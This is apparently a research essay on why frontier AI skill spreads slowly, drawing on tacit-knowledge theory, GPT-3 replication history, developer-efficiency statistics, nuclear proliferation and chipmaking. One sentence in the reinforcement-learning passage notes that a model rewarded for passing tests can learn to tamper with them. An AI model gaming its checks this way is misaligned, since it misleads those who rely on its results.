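A follower that loses access to a leader's models can still read papers, buy chips and run experiments, but it may lack the skill that comes from having trained large models before. The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi described this kind of skill in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966), arguing that people know more than they can tell. For example, most people can pick out a friend's face in a crowd but could not describe it well enough for a stranger to do the same.

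In *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, the sociologist Harry Collins traces his interest in the subject to the early 1970s, when he found that scientists learning to build a new kind of laser needed contact with someone who already knew how. He now distinguishes three kinds of tacit knowledge. Relational tacit knowledge stays unwritten for incidental reasons, such as secrecy or an expert not realising what a learner needs to hear. Somatic tacit knowledge is held in the body, like balance on a bicycle, and science could in principle make it explicit. Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a community, and Collins does not foresee anyone writing it down. In his example, machines can take over much of a master baker's work, but deciding how much variation in a loaf is acceptable depends on what people expect of bread.

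Very little of the skill in AI training is somatic in Collins's sense. The work doesn't require steady hands, and nearly everything an engineer does passes through code or commands that a computer can record. But an outsider reading that code would not learn why the engineer chose one setting over another, or which fluctuation in a graph made her stop a run. Most of this knowledge is relational, since she could explain it if asked. A little is probably collective, such as a research group's shared sense of which results to believe.

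*What Papers Don't Tell You* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) adapts the three kinds to machine-learning papers. It classifies the knowledge needed to settle a decision that a paper leaves open. The knowledge is relational if a follower needs only the paper, the papers it cites and their code, somatic if they also need the results of running their own attempt, and collective if they also need similar programs from across the field. With all of this material, the study's AI agents rebuilt the code for 40 recent papers, and the results differed from those of the official code by 10% on average.

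These definitions leave out anything that no amount of material would reveal, so the experiment can't show whether such knowledge exists. They do help explain why frontier training is harder to copy than an academic paper. Leaders keep most of their code private, so followers have less of $R_1$, and $R_2$ is far more expensive. One attempt at an academic method may take a few hours on a few chips, while a full attempt at a frontier model costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Much of a veteran's experience is knowing how past training runs turned out. A newcomer with enough compute can learn a good part of this by doing similar runs, which makes skill and compute hard to separate.

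### Secrets and skill

Much of what followers lack is secret but not strictly tacit. For instance, a developer's training data mixture is a list of sources and percentages in a file. Collins counts such secrets as relational tacit knowledge, because an outsider has to get them from an insider whether or not they are written down. But for predicting how knowledge spreads, it is better to treat them as codified knowledge that the owner is hiding.

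A written secret can leak all at once if a thief copies the file, and an employee who leaves for a rival may remember the main figures. Unwritten skill isn't in any file, so it moves with people, as when an engineer changes jobs and notices that her new colleagues are about to make a mistake she has seen before. If the skill depends on several people who are used to working together, hiring one of them brings only part of it.

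Outsiders can also work out a secret for themselves. Epoch AI gives the example of AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins. A small team of academics came close to reproducing it within seven months of its release, although little information about it was public.

Nobody outside the leading laboratories can tell how much of their advantage is written down but kept secret and how much is unwritten skill. Companies with thousands of employees presumably have to write a lot down to work together. If so, their lead is more vulnerable to theft than the term "tacit knowledge" suggests.

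### Where the skill lies

Choosing training data is partly a search problem. If a developer has ten sources and considers five possible amounts of each, there are $5^{10}$, or nearly 10 million, mixtures. The developer can test only a few of them, even in small models, so someone who can guess roughly which mixtures are good helps a great deal.

Developers also have to predict from small runs what will work in a large one. Suppose recipe A makes an error of 1.00 in a small experiment, and the error falls by 10% with each tenfold increase in compute. Recipe B starts at 1.05 but falls by 12%. With 10,000 times as much compute, the errors are

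$$1.00 \times 0.90^4 \approx 0.66 \qquad \text{and} \qquad 1.05 \times 0.88^4 \approx 0.63,$$

so B is better, though it looked worse in the small experiment. Real measurements are noisier than this, so it takes judgement to spot such a case. Since laboratories spend most of their compute on experiments, a team that is good at deciding which ones to drop can save a lot of money.

Large training runs are also interrupted often. When Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on about 16,000 chips, it recorded 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or about one every three hours. At that rate, a single chip would cause an interruption about once every six years, so someone who has only trained small models may never have dealt with one.

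Meta's engineers kept a log while training an earlier model, OPT-175B, on 992 chips. In about two months, they restarted the run by hand at least 35 times and replaced more than 100 machines. Sometimes the model's error suddenly shot up, which was harder to diagnose than a dead chip. The engineers then had to decide how far back to restart the run and which settings to change. By publishing the log, Meta turned some of this experience into codified knowledge that other teams could use.

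Reinforcement learning calls for a different kind of judgement. DeepSeek's GRPO method, for example, compares several attempts at the same task, so the model learns nothing when they all get the same score. If a model solves a task 1% of the time, a group of four attempts will all fail in 96% of cases ($0.99^4$), which wastes nearly all the compute. If it succeeds half the time, only one group in eight is wasted. Task designers therefore have to choose tasks the model sometimes solves, and switch to harder ones as it improves. They must also notice cheating, such as when a model rewarded for passing tests learns to tamper with them.

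### Who managed to copy GPT-3

The most detailed history of a follower's difficulties is Ben Cottier's *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, published by Rethink Priorities. It traces who built models similar to GPT-3 in the two and a half years after OpenAI described it in May 2020. DeepMind had a better model within seven months, but the first successful attempt to replicate GPT-3 itself, Meta's OPT-175B, came after 23 months. EleutherAI, an independent group of researchers, also tried to replicate it, with free computing from a cloud company, but only got as far as a model with 20 billion parameters, compared with GPT-3's 175 billion.

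Cottier concluded that compute had been the main obstacle to building a model like GPT-3, and expertise the second. He was 85% confident that no university, very small company, independent group or state laboratory had built such a model alone. For a typical project, he estimated that compute cost 16 times as much as salaries, with a 90% interval of 3 to 81. Salaries understate the difficulty of getting expertise, however, because experienced people may be hard to find at any price. DeepMind and Google already had the money and the engineers, and were slower than they could have been mainly because they had not realised how useful such a model would be.

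Cottier also worked out how skill and money can replace each other. In his model, a team with a budget of $B$ dollars can put

$$Q = \frac{B}{c} \times \frac{U}{K D}$$

calculations into its final training run. Here $c$ is the rental price of a calculation at a chip's top speed, and $U$ is the fraction of that speed the team achieves. $K$ is the total compute divided by the compute in the final run, so it rises with every experiment and failed attempt. $D$ is the fraction of the rental price the team actually pays, which is lower if it owns its chips.

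A top laboratory might have reached $U = 0.5$ and $K = 2$, while a less experienced team might have managed $U = 0.3$ and $K = 5$. The top laboratory would then get about four times as much out of the same budget. Owning chips could double that advantage, but this gain would come more from wealth than from skill. Rethink Priorities estimated that replicating GPT-3 on $2 million would take talent and hardware that only the top three to seven laboratories had, but that four people with two years' experience between them could do it with $10 million.

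All of this evidence is historical. Free software for large training runs spared teams such as Meta's some of the engineering, and such tools have since improved. But a frontier run in 2026 uses far more chips, and reinforcement learning has added problems that nobody faced in 2022.

### Rich newcomers and poor experts

If skill limits the spread of frontier AI more than compute does, rich newcomers should struggle and skilled teams with few chips should do well. If compute is the main limit, we should see the opposite. In practice, a rich newcomer can hire veterans, so its progress shows how quickly money can buy skill, not how well a team does without it.

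Meta's Llama 3.1 caught up with the best closed models, but Llama 4, released nine months later in April 2025, was a disappointment. According to Epoch AI, Meta reportedly discussed abandoning Behemoth, the largest version of Llama 4, in favour of a closed model. Meta had plenty of money and chips, so the cause must lie elsewhere. Meta may have lacked skill, since what a company knows how to do can change when people leave or a different group takes charge. Bad luck and bad management are also possible explanations.

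Meta then went on a hiring spree and set up a new laboratory, which released Muse Spark about nine months later, in April 2026. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 the same month. Amazon tested the open version of Muse Spark on the programming test DeepSWE, where it scored 56.6% and GPT-5.5 scored 69.2%. On one set of Amazon's unpublished software tasks, the scores were 28.1% and 55.3%. Meta's spending therefore produced a usable model within a year, but not a leading one. These scores may understate what the new team can do, since Meta keeps its strongest model closed.

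Elon Musk's company xAI, founded in 2023, did better. By February 2025 its Grok 3 was competing with the leading models on public tests. Its founders included veterans of DeepMind, Google and OpenAI, so it began with a good deal of skill. It also used an enormous amount of compute. Epoch AI thinks Grok 3 and Grok 4 were probably inefficient for their size, which would make sense if xAI was using extra compute to make up for inexperience. This suggests a newcomer can overcome a lack of skill if it is willing to waste some compute, although xAI has not joined the three leaders.

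DeepSeek and Moonshot are skilled teams with few chips. By Raschka's measure, R1 and Moonshot's recent Kimi models came out about two to four months after the closed models they matched, and R1 may have taken only a tenth of o1's compute. These results support the view that skill matters, but also show that the leading American companies are not the only ones that have it.

Distillation and OpenAI's example may explain some of this success. The two companies are also the survivors among many Chinese laboratories, so a typical team with the same budget would probably have done worse. Tang Jie, who runs Zhipu, another successful Chinese laboratory, has said that the gap between American and Chinese AI may be widening.

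Amazon looks most like the rich newcomer that stumbles. *Amazon Unveils Ergo, Its First Open-Weights AI Model for Coding Agents* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Ergo is the first model from a team the company assembled 11 months earlier. Ergo trails Kimi K3.1 Pro by about three months, and Kimi beats it on eight of the nine public tests in Amazon's own comparison.

But Ergo beats Kimi on all three of Amazon's unpublished tests, so some of Kimi's lead may come from tuning to public ones, unless Amazon built Ergo with its own tasks in mind. Amazon also designed Ergo to be fast, and may have traded some ability for speed. On one set of software tasks, Ergo averaged 14.3 minutes and Kimi 21.7. Moonshot may also have benefited from distillation. Amazon is far richer than Moonshot, but we can't infer from that how much compute it gave a new team. In any case, a three-month deficit after 11 months'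 work is fairly small.

### A statistical estimate

A handful of cases with so many complications can't settle the matter. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, tried to separate skill from compute statistically, using 809 models from October 2022 to March 2025. They related each model's result $Y$ on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, to its training compute $c$:

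$$Y = \beta_0 + \beta \log_{10} c + \delta + \nu + \varepsilon.$$

$Y$ is the logarithm of the odds of a correct answer, $\delta$ is progress that all developers share, $\nu$ is the developer's own advantage, and $\varepsilon$ is the effect specific to the model. An advantage of $\nu$ has the same effect as multiplying compute by $10^{\nu/\beta}$. For DeepSeek, $\nu$ is 0.282 and $\beta$ is 0.789, so a small developer would need about 2.3 times as much compute to get the same result, other things being equal.

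Differences between developers explain 14% to 18% of the variation in scores. They matter less at the frontier, where compute accounts for 80% to 90% of performance. Extra compute added 2.9 to $Y$ between Llama 2 70B, the best model at the start of the period, and GPT-4.5, the best at the end, while OpenAI's advantage over Meta added only 0.3.

The developer term includes more than skill, and Mertens and colleagues list good datasets and teacher models among its possible sources. For instance, Nvidia's Minitron 4B was the smallest model from a major developer to reach a certain low score. Nvidia made it by cutting down a larger model and retraining what was left, so some of its apparent efficiency came from the compute used to train the larger model.

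The estimates for individual companies are also fragile. OpenAI's estimated compute efficiency advantage over Meta is about 2x across all models but about 30x among large models alone. The large-model comparison also ranks xAI as the most efficient developer, which contradicts Epoch AI's view of Grok. The compute figures for large closed models are one website's estimates, and the analysis excludes reasoning models, for which DeepSeek is best known.

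Even within one company, a model at the 90th percentile of compute efficiency gets 41 times as much out of its compute as one at the 10th. Some of this gap reflects different aims, since a model tuned for programming may do poorly on a general test. But if a company's skill carried over fully to every model it trained, its models would probably not vary so much.

### How much of the lag is skill

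The worked example from earlier sections gives a rough upper limit. Suppose the leader has $c$ times as much compute as the follower, and the follower's compute goes $d$ times further thanks to distillation. Let $s$ be the leader's advantage from skill and secret methods. If effective compute at the frontier grows 14-fold a year, a lag of $L$ years means that

$$14^L = \frac{c\,s}{d}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad s = \frac{d}{c} \times 14^L.$$

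By the previous section's calculation, a tenth of the leader's compute and a fourfold gain from distillation are enough to explain a four-month lag, so $s$ is about 1. If the follower is really eight months behind, $s$ is 2.3, and skill accounts for just under four of those months. If the gain from distillation is smaller, skill again accounts for little or none of the lag.

How much of the lag comes from skill and secrets depends heavily on the gap in compute. If the follower has a fifth of the leader's compute instead of a tenth, skill and secrets account for three months of a four-month lag, or seven months of an eight-month one. The estimate of a tenth is based on MiniMax and Zhipu, and Moonshot and DeepSeek may have more. For followers with as little compute as MiniMax and Zhipu, skill and secrets probably account for no more than half the lag, and the strictly unwritten part must be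 smaller.

Acquiring the skill seems to take newcomers longer than established followers. Meta's rebuilt laboratory, Amazon's new team and xAI took between nine months and two years to produce a competitive model, although some of that time went on building data centres and training the model. All three could afford to hire people who had done it before. A company or government that couldn't afford to hire them would presumably take longer, but these cases don't show how much longer.

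## Nuclear weapons: why predicted proliferation did not happen

Unlike Meta, Amazon and xAI, governments seeking nuclear weapons could seldom hire anyone who had done the work before. Over more than eighty years of such efforts, experts repeatedly predicted that the weapons would spread much further than they did. This history is therefore a good test of the idea that nobody can stop knowledge from spreading once it exists.

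### Forecasts and outcomes

*Predicting Proliferation* (Yusuf, 2009) compared six decades of forecasts by American intelligence agencies and independent experts with what happened. Most of the forecasts were far too pessimistic. In February 1963 Robert McNamara, the US defence secretary, told President Kennedy that at least eight more countries might have nuclear weapons within a decade. He thought many others could follow, because production costs would fall by a factor of two to five. A month later, Kennedy warned at a press conference that there could be 15 to 25 nuclear states by the 1970s.

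| Forecast | Prediction | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| US intelligence, 1946 | First Soviet test between 1950 and 1953 | 1949 |
| US intelligence, 1957 | First Chinese test after 1967 | 1964 |
| McNamara, 1963 | At least eight new nuclear states within a decade | Two (China and Israel) |
| Kennedy, 1963 | 15 to 25 nuclear states by the 1970s | At most eight by the end of 1979 |
| US intelligence, 1966 | First Indian test in 1967 | 1974 |
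| Leonard Beaton, 1966 | 32 nuclear states by 1995 | Eight |

The eight nuclear states in 1979 include India, which called its 1974 test a peaceful explosion, and South Africa, which later dismantled its weapons. Today there are nine: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, China, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea.

Some countries got the bomb sooner than expected. Five days before the first Soviet test, American analysts were still predicting that it would happen in mid-1953. In 1957 they expected China to need more than a decade, but it took seven years. Both governments badly wanted the bomb and put enormous resources into getting it.

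The forecasters listed every country that later built the bomb, but they also wrongly listed many that never did. By Yusuf's count, there would have been at least 19 nuclear powers by 2009 if every country that was ever a leading suspect had built the bomb. Most of the countries on the lists never started a weapons programme.

Yusuf found no forecast disputing that the spread of nuclear weapons was inevitable. Even the optimists hoped only to slow it. In 1960 the British politician Denis Healey wrote that no country had yet resisted making atomic weapons once it was able to. This was a fair description of the few countries that were able to by then, but it soon stopped being true.

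### The argument from unwritten skill

One possible reason nuclear weapons spread slowly is that building them is harder to learn than written designs suggest. In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, the sociologists MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) argued that building the bomb depends on tacit knowledge, which people gain through practice and can't fully write down. They claimed that if designers stopped working and died without training successors, nuclear weapons would in a qualified sense have been "uninvented", and anyone who wanted them again would have to repeat much of the original discovery process.

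Their article, which MacKenzie (1996) reprinted in *Knowing Machines*, begins with Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs. In 1942 its future director, Robert Oppenheimer, thought that about six physicists could solve the theoretical problems. The first plan for the laboratory had room for 38 scientists and assistants and five secretaries. Less than three years later, the laboratory had a technical staff of about 3,000. The physicists had understood most of the relevant science from the start but greatly underestimated the engineering.

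MacKenzie and Spinardi also interviewed nearly fifty current and former staff of nuclear weapons laboratories. The designers used computer simulations with up to a million lines of code, but said it took experience to know when to trust the results. A new designer needed about five years to become useful and perhaps ten to be fully trained. In the late 1980s the United States had only about fifty good designers. One designer tried to put everything he knew into a secret textbook and found it impossible.

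MacKenzie and Spinardi acknowledge that the designers had a motive for stressing their own judgement. Some were resisting a ban on nuclear testing, and testing was how they developed that judgement and proved it to others. The designers also worked on highly refined weapons, and simpler ones tolerate more error.

Later programmes are better evidence. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, gave Soviet intelligence a detailed description of the American bomb. Copying it took Soviet scientists four years, slightly longer than the Americans had taken to invent it. Yuli Khariton, who led the Soviet design work, said they still had to do all the same calculations and experiments. Britain had an even better start, because more than twenty of its scientists had worked at Los Alamos and some helped write a manual from memory. The British bomb still took five years, and its designers had to depart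 from the American design.

However, a lack of skill only partly explains these delays. The Soviet Union also had to build an industry to produce fissile material, the uranium or plutonium that a bomb needs, in a country devastated by war. Britain had less money for this than the United States, and other parts of the British state were reluctant to release skilled staff. The overall times don't show how long either team spent learning and how long it spent waiting for factories and material.

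Livermore, the United States' second weapons laboratory, opened in 1952. It did not have to build an industry, and its staff could read everything Los Alamos had written down. Its first two tests, in 1953, failed, and it had no success until March 1955. But Livermore had chosen to try something new instead of copying Los Alamos, so its failures may have had more to do with ambition than with inexperience.

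Foreign programmes did better. As far as MacKenzie and Spinardi could establish, every one succeeded in its first test. They accept this as evidence against a strong version of their argument. If unwritten skill were close to impossible to acquire without a teacher, some of these tests should have failed. Newcomers evidently could acquire the skill, though it took them time.

Dennis reached much the same conclusion in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, published in the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence*. He thinks a country without the skill will fail more often at first, spend more and take longer, but probably won't have to give up. For example, Dennis cites news reports that China gave Pakistan a bomb design and enough uranium for two weapons in 1982. He judges that this did little to speed up Pakistan's programme, because its engineers still had to learn how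 to build the bomb.

The "uninvention" claim is weaker than it sounds. MacKenzie and Spinardi had in mind a break of perhaps two generations, and they admitted that anyone starting again would know that a bomb was possible and roughly how hard it was to make, and could draw on skills from civilian nuclear power. In a newspaper article, *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, they also said they could not rule out that people willing to take short cuts might build a crude device fairly quickly. Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, treats the loss of tacit knowledge as one part of making disarmament hard to reverse, alongside changes in the materials, the institutions and the political meaning of the weapons.

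### The Nth Country Experiment

In 1964 the Livermore laboratory asked two young physicists with no experience in weapons design to design a nuclear weapon using only public sources, according to the National Security Archive (2025), which publishes declassified government documents. The laboratory wanted to see how far they could get. It named the test after the "Nth country", analysts' term for the next, unknown country to get the bomb. A third physicist joined in 1965, and one of the original two left the following year. They could use the laboratory's computers, but could communicate with the committee overseeing them only in writing, so that no one's facial expressions would give them a hint.

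The physicists finished their design in December 1966, after about three person-years of work. Nobody built it, but James Frank, an experienced weapons designer, told them it would have made "a pretty impressive bang", roughly on the scale of Hiroshima.

This result is strong evidence against the idea that designing a nuclear weapon requires previous weapons experience. But Frank doubted that just any three physicists could have done the same, because these three were in the top quarter of Americans with doctorates in physics. Unlike the scientists at Los Alamos, they also knew that a bomb was possible, and they could consult twenty more years of published research.

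The historian Alex Wellerstein, in *Weekly Document 8 Reexamining the Nth Country Experiment 1967* (2012), points out that designing a bomb on paper is trivial compared with producing the material, making the parts and putting them together without killing yourself. According to an estimate in the report on the experiment, the plants to produce the plutonium would cost $60 million, and running them would take several hundred people and about $10 million a year.

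The experiment conflicts less with MacKenzie and Spinardi's history than it first appears to. The Soviet and British teams had most of their trouble with manufacturing, which the three physicists never attempted. Their success shows that able beginners can work out a basic design from books, but it is little evidence of how long they would need to learn to run a weapons factory. The AI equivalent would be three clever graduates writing a good plan for a frontier training run without ever having kept 16,000 chips working for two months.

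### Why capable countries did without

The National Security Archive calls access to fissile material the most significant barrier to the spread of nuclear weapons. Producing it takes large, expensive plants that are hard to hide, which helps explain why no terrorist group has built a bomb. But the difficulty of getting this material does not explain why so many rich countries have not built one. In 1957 American intelligence thought that Canada, France and Sweden could each make nuclear weapons within ten years from their own resources, but only France did.

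According to Yusuf, the forecasters' main error was to confuse the ability to build a bomb with the desire for one. This explanation can become circular, because one can always say that a country without a bomb did not want one enough. McNamara's memorandum allows a fairer test, since he rated each country's desire for a bomb before anyone knew which countries would build one.

He rated China's motivation "high" and Israel's "moderate to high", and they were the only two of his eight countries to get the bomb within the decade. He rated West Germany's "moderate" and that of the other five, Australia, India, Japan, South Africa and Sweden, "low" or "unclear". Of these six, only India and South Africa ever built nuclear weapons, and both took more than ten years. Kennedy left the ratings out of his public warning, but they predicted events much better than a list of countries with the necessary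 industry would have. One exception was Egypt, which was rated as high as Israel but never built a bomb.

The British writers Leonard Beaton and John Maddox had also looked at motives. In 1962 they listed ten countries that would be able to build a bomb by 1971 and judged that only China had decided to build one. They expected India, Israel, Sweden and Canada to keep choosing not to, and were right only about Sweden and Canada. A country's intentions can change within a few years, whereas its ability to build a bomb usually changes slowly.

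Security guarantees are one reason countries did not want the bomb. In 1960 American intelligence predicted that European allies would hold back as long as they believed the United States would defend them. West Germany and Japan fit this explanation well. But Britain and France built their own weapons despite being allies of the United States, and neutral Sweden gave up the idea without a formal guarantee.

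The Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which most countries have promised not to acquire nuclear weapons, came into force in 1970. American intelligence had already removed all the rich countries from its list of leading suspects in 1966, so the treaty cannot be what first changed their minds. It may well have helped keep them from reconsidering. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006.

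Threats also mattered, especially to countries that relied on American protection. In the 1970s the United States pressed South Korea and Taiwan to end their nuclear weapons work, largely by threatening to withdraw that protection. This makes it difficult to say how much of their restraint was due to the threat and how much to the protection itself.

None of this explains why, among countries that did want the bomb, later programmes took longer to get it. By MacKenzie and Spinardi's dates, the first four programmes (American, Soviet, British and French) took three to five years. The next four (Chinese, Israeli, Indian and South African) took eight to eleven, although far more information was public by then.

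In *Achieving Nuclear Ambitions* (2012), the political scientist Jacques Hymans argues that rulers of states with weak institutions tend to mismanage and ruin their nuclear programmes by interfering with their scientists, demanding quick results and rewarding loyalty over competence. Dennis credits much of the American programme's success to good management by General Leslie Groves, who had already managed the construction of the Pentagon.

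Poverty, secrecy and political hesitation could also explain the longer times. India, for example, spent years deciding whether it wanted a bomb. Hymans's explanation works best for governments that were clearly determined to build one and spent heavily but still failed.

### Libya's attempt to buy a bomb

Libya is the closest example of a country whose main obstacle to nuclear weapons was a lack of skill. Muammar Gaddafi's government wanted the weapons, had oil money and found a willing supplier in A. Q. Khan, a Pakistani engineer who ran a black market in nuclear technology. Dennis reports that Khan apparently promised Libya a complete, ready-to-use production system. His network also gave Libya weapon design documents. When Libya gave up its programme in December 2003, it had no bomb, and much of the equipment was still in crates.

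Dennis doubts that anyone in Libya could have operated such a system. Gaddafi had already bought advanced conventional weapons that his own forces could not use. The Libyans would have had to learn nearly everything themselves unless Khan had also sent a large team of Pakistani specialists, in which case Libya would have depended on its supplier for as long as it wanted a working weapons programme.

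But we can't tell how much of Libya's failure was due to a lack of skill. Khan's network had not delivered everything it promised, and the equipment may have been faulty. Bad management would have produced much the same result as a lack of skill, and Libya probably suffered from both. Libya then gave up its programme as part of a deal with the United States and Britain, so we will never know whether its engineers would have learned in time. The case does show that a rich buyer with a helpful supplier can still be years away from a bomb.

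Iraq got further. It was better than most at buying equipment, but its staff still needed time to learn how to use it. By the Gulf War of 1991, they still had problems to solve in both producing fissile material and designing a weapon. According to Dennis, Iran seems to have tried to save time by bringing in a former Soviet weapons scientist to teach its engineers. AI companies also save time by hiring from their rivals, but they can do it openly and on a much larger scale.

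### What carries over to AI

The main reason so few countries have nuclear weapons is probably that most did not want them. A bomb is expensive, earns nothing and can alarm a country's neighbours and allies. Lack of desire will do much less to slow the spread of AI, because an AI model can earn money and nearly every government and large company wants to use one. Doubts once slowed Google and DeepMind, but no longer did after ChatGPT succeeded.

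But few of these governments and companies need to build a model themselves. Renting a model through an API is a little like relying on an ally's nuclear weapons, because customers who trust the supplier have little reason to pay for their own training run. If they start to worry that the supplier will cut them off, more of them will want to build or download a model. Analysts in the 1970s similarly feared that Japan, South Korea and Taiwan would build nuclear weapons if they stopped trusting American promises to defend them.

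Kennedy's forecast may also have been wrong partly because people took it seriously. Yusuf thinks the Kennedy and Johnson administrations may have emphasised arms control because intelligence analysts had told them agreements could slow the spread. If so, Kennedy's warning helped prevent what it predicted, and today's total of nine nuclear-armed states does not show that it was foolish. A warning that a dangerous AI capability will soon be everywhere could also turn out to be wrong because people act on it.

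Believing that spread is inevitable can also lead governments to give up too early. In 1975 the CIA named ten countries that had the potential and the incentive to develop nuclear explosives. It thought the most realistic policy was to delay these countries and space out the dates at which they succeeded. Only two of the ten, Pakistan and South Africa, built nuclear weapons. If the American government had assumed that it couldn't stop the other eight, it would have had no reason to put pressure on South Korea or Taiwan.

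The biggest difference is that an AI model can be copied whole, with the engineers' skill built into it. A bomb can't be copied this way, and it needs constant maintenance. Dennis notes that maintaining nuclear weapons costs a country millions or even billions of dollars a year. A model's weights don't wear out, and once it is trained, its users don't need the judgement of the engineers who built it. If Libya had obtained the weights of a strong model instead of crates of machinery, a few competent programmers with enough chips could have had it running within days.

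Unwritten skill therefore slows followers who want to build a model, but hardly affects those who can download one. "Uninvention" would be limited in the same way. If every laboratory stopped training large models for two generations, the people who knew how would retire and die, and their successors might have to relearn a good deal, but the models that developers had already published would still work.

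## Chips and jet engines: leads that lasted decades

Few countries make advanced computer chips or jet engines, and a lack of desire does not explain why. Both earn a great deal of money, and China has spent decades and many billions of dollars trying to make its own. It had the basic science, plenty of engineers and many stolen documents, yet the leaders stayed ahead for decades. Technology therefore does not always spread quickly once its principles are public.

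### Why chips are hard to copy

A chip factory builds billions of switches, layer by layer, on a disc of silicon called a wafer. It coats the wafer with a light-sensitive material and projects a pattern onto it, a process called photolithography. Then it etches away some of the surface, deposits new material and starts on the next layer. A leading-edge chip goes through hundreds of steps and takes about three months to finish. An engineer who changes an early step may have to wait that long to find out whether the chips work.

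The proportion of chips that work is the yield. In a simple model, defects land on the wafer at random, with $D$ defects per square centimetre, so a chip with area $A$ escapes them with probability

$$Y = e^{-AD}.$$

If there is one defect for every 10 cm², 90% of 1 cm² phone chips work, but only 45% of 8 cm² AI chips do. With five times as many defects, those figures fall to 61% and 2%. Manufacturers can rescue some faulty AI chips by switching off the damaged parts, but a factory that makes phone chips well enough may still be far from making AI chips cheaply.

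Engineers reduce defects by processing a lot of wafers. A fault that ruins one wafer in 10,000 turns up ten times a month in a factory that processes 100,000 wafers a month, but only about once every eight years in one that processes 100 a month. The cause may also be specific to one factory, such as vibration, the water supply or a machine that runs slightly warm. Intel dealt with this through a policy called Copy Exactly!, under which it equipped new factories as near-duplicates of one that already worked.

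The table gives the approximate year four companies began producing each generation of chips. TSMC is Taiwanese, Samsung South Korean, Intel American and SMIC Chinese. Names such as "7 nm" no longer correspond to any measurement on the chip, but a smaller number means more switches in the same area. Intel names its generations differently, so the table matches its chips to the nearest equivalents.

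| Generation | TSMC | Samsung | Intel | SMIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14–16 nm | 2015 | 2015 | 2014 | 2019 |
| 7 nm | 2018 | 2018 | 2019 | 2021 |
| 5 nm | 2020 | 2020 | 2023 | – |
| 3 nm | 2022 | 2022 | 2024 | – |
| 2 nm | 2025 | 2025 | 2025 | – |

Intel led the chip industry for decades, then lost its lead when its equivalent of rivals' 7 nm process arrived about three years late. It had money, experience and access to the same machines as its rivals, which shows that even the best company can fall behind. The leading group remains small, with three companies now making the most advanced chips, down from more than twenty in the early 2000s.

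SMIC was catching up with TSMC for a while. It reached 14 nm four years after TSMC and 7 nm about three years after, with help from Liang Mong-song, a former TSMC research director who became SMIC's joint chief executive in 2017. But 7 nm is still the most advanced generation that China makes, according to *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress* (Low, Turner and Dean, 2026). SMIC therefore went from about three years behind in 2021 to eight years behind in 2026, mainly because it cannot buy the machine that its competitors use.

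### The machine only ASML makes

The narrowest line that a photolithography machine can print in one exposure has a width of roughly

$$w = k\,\frac{\lambda}{N},$$

where $\lambda$ is the wavelength of the light, $N$ measures how wide a cone of light the optics can gather, and $k$ can't go below 0.25. Immersion deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines, which put a layer of water between the lens and the wafer, use light of 193 nm and have an $N$ of 1.35. Their limit is about 36 nm. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines use light of 13.5 nm, and with an $N$ of 0.33 their limit is about 10 nm.

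A factory with only DUV machines can split a fine pattern into several exposures. TSMC made its first 7 nm chips this way, which is why SMIC could follow it. But each extra exposure takes time and has to line up almost perfectly with the others, so costs rise and yields fall. Low and colleagues say China can't effectively go beyond 7 nm without EUV.

Only the Dutch company ASML makes commercial EUV machines. Each has more than 100,000 components, and ASML relies on 5,100 suppliers. Reuters' *Inside China’s ‘Manhattan Project’ to rival Western chip power* (2025) describes how the machine fires lasers at molten tin 50,000 times a second, creating a 200,000°C plasma that gives off the light. The German company Zeiss makes the mirrors that focus it, and each mirror takes months to make. ASML had a working prototype in 2001, but chipmakers didn't sell chips made with its EUV machines until 2019.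 Because of export controls, no customer in China has ever received one.

Reuters reported in December 2025 that a secret laboratory in Shenzhen had completed its own prototype early that year. The prototype fills nearly a whole factory floor and produces extreme ultraviolet light, but at the time of the report it had not made a working chip. Former ASML engineers, some working under false names, built it with parts from older ASML machines and from second-hand dealers. About 100 recent graduates take apart and reassemble components while a camera above each desk films them. Reuters' sources said that copying the machines would have been nearly impossible without the ASML veterans.

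This is good evidence that unwritten skill moves with people, and that a determined state can hire them. It also shows how little a few people can bring with them. The project has struggled most with the optics, which ASML buys from Zeiss. A team that recruits from ASML learns how to assemble the machine, but it is Zeiss's staff who know how to make the mirrors.

The Chinese government wants working chips from the prototype by 2028, though people close to the project think 2030 is more realistic. Low and colleagues expect commercial-scale production only in the late 2030s. Both timelines could be right, because a few working chips are much easier to make than millions of cheap ones. ASML took 18 years to go from its first prototype to commercial chips. At that pace, China would get there in 2043, or in 2037 if it took a third less time. Tom's Hardware's *China's EUV technology 'at a similar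 stage to ASML in 2004'* cites an analyst's comparison that would put China about 15 years from commercial chips at ASML's pace.

These forecasts are all based on a single precedent. China could be faster than ASML was because it knows that EUV works and can study existing machines, or slower because it lacks ASML's access to the best suppliers in the world. Jeff Koch, a former ASML engineer quoted by Reuters, has no doubt that China can do it and thinks the only question is when.

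Western executives have estimated that China is 10 to 15 years behind in EUV lithography. 快科技's *中国距离EUV光刻机还有多远* (2026) reports that Christophe Fouquet, ASML's chief executive, gave this range in November 2026, and Rahmoune's *Machine EUV* (2026) reports an estimate of about 15 years from the head of Zeiss. But ASML's chief executive gave the same range in 2024, so either China did not narrow the gap in two years or the figure is only a rough impression. Both companies also benefit if investors believe that competition is far away.

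Chinese announcements deserve at least as much caution. In October 2026 the Shanghai start-up Langdao Silex showed a prototype EUV light source. It said that 90% of the components were Chinese and that the light source would reach the market in three to five years. Jo (2026), in *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide*, found that the prototype's performance was far below what commercial production needs. Ahn Jin-ho, a South Korean specialist in EUV, said that China had announced a less advanced lithography machine some years earlier, and that he had yet to hear of anyone using it in mass production.

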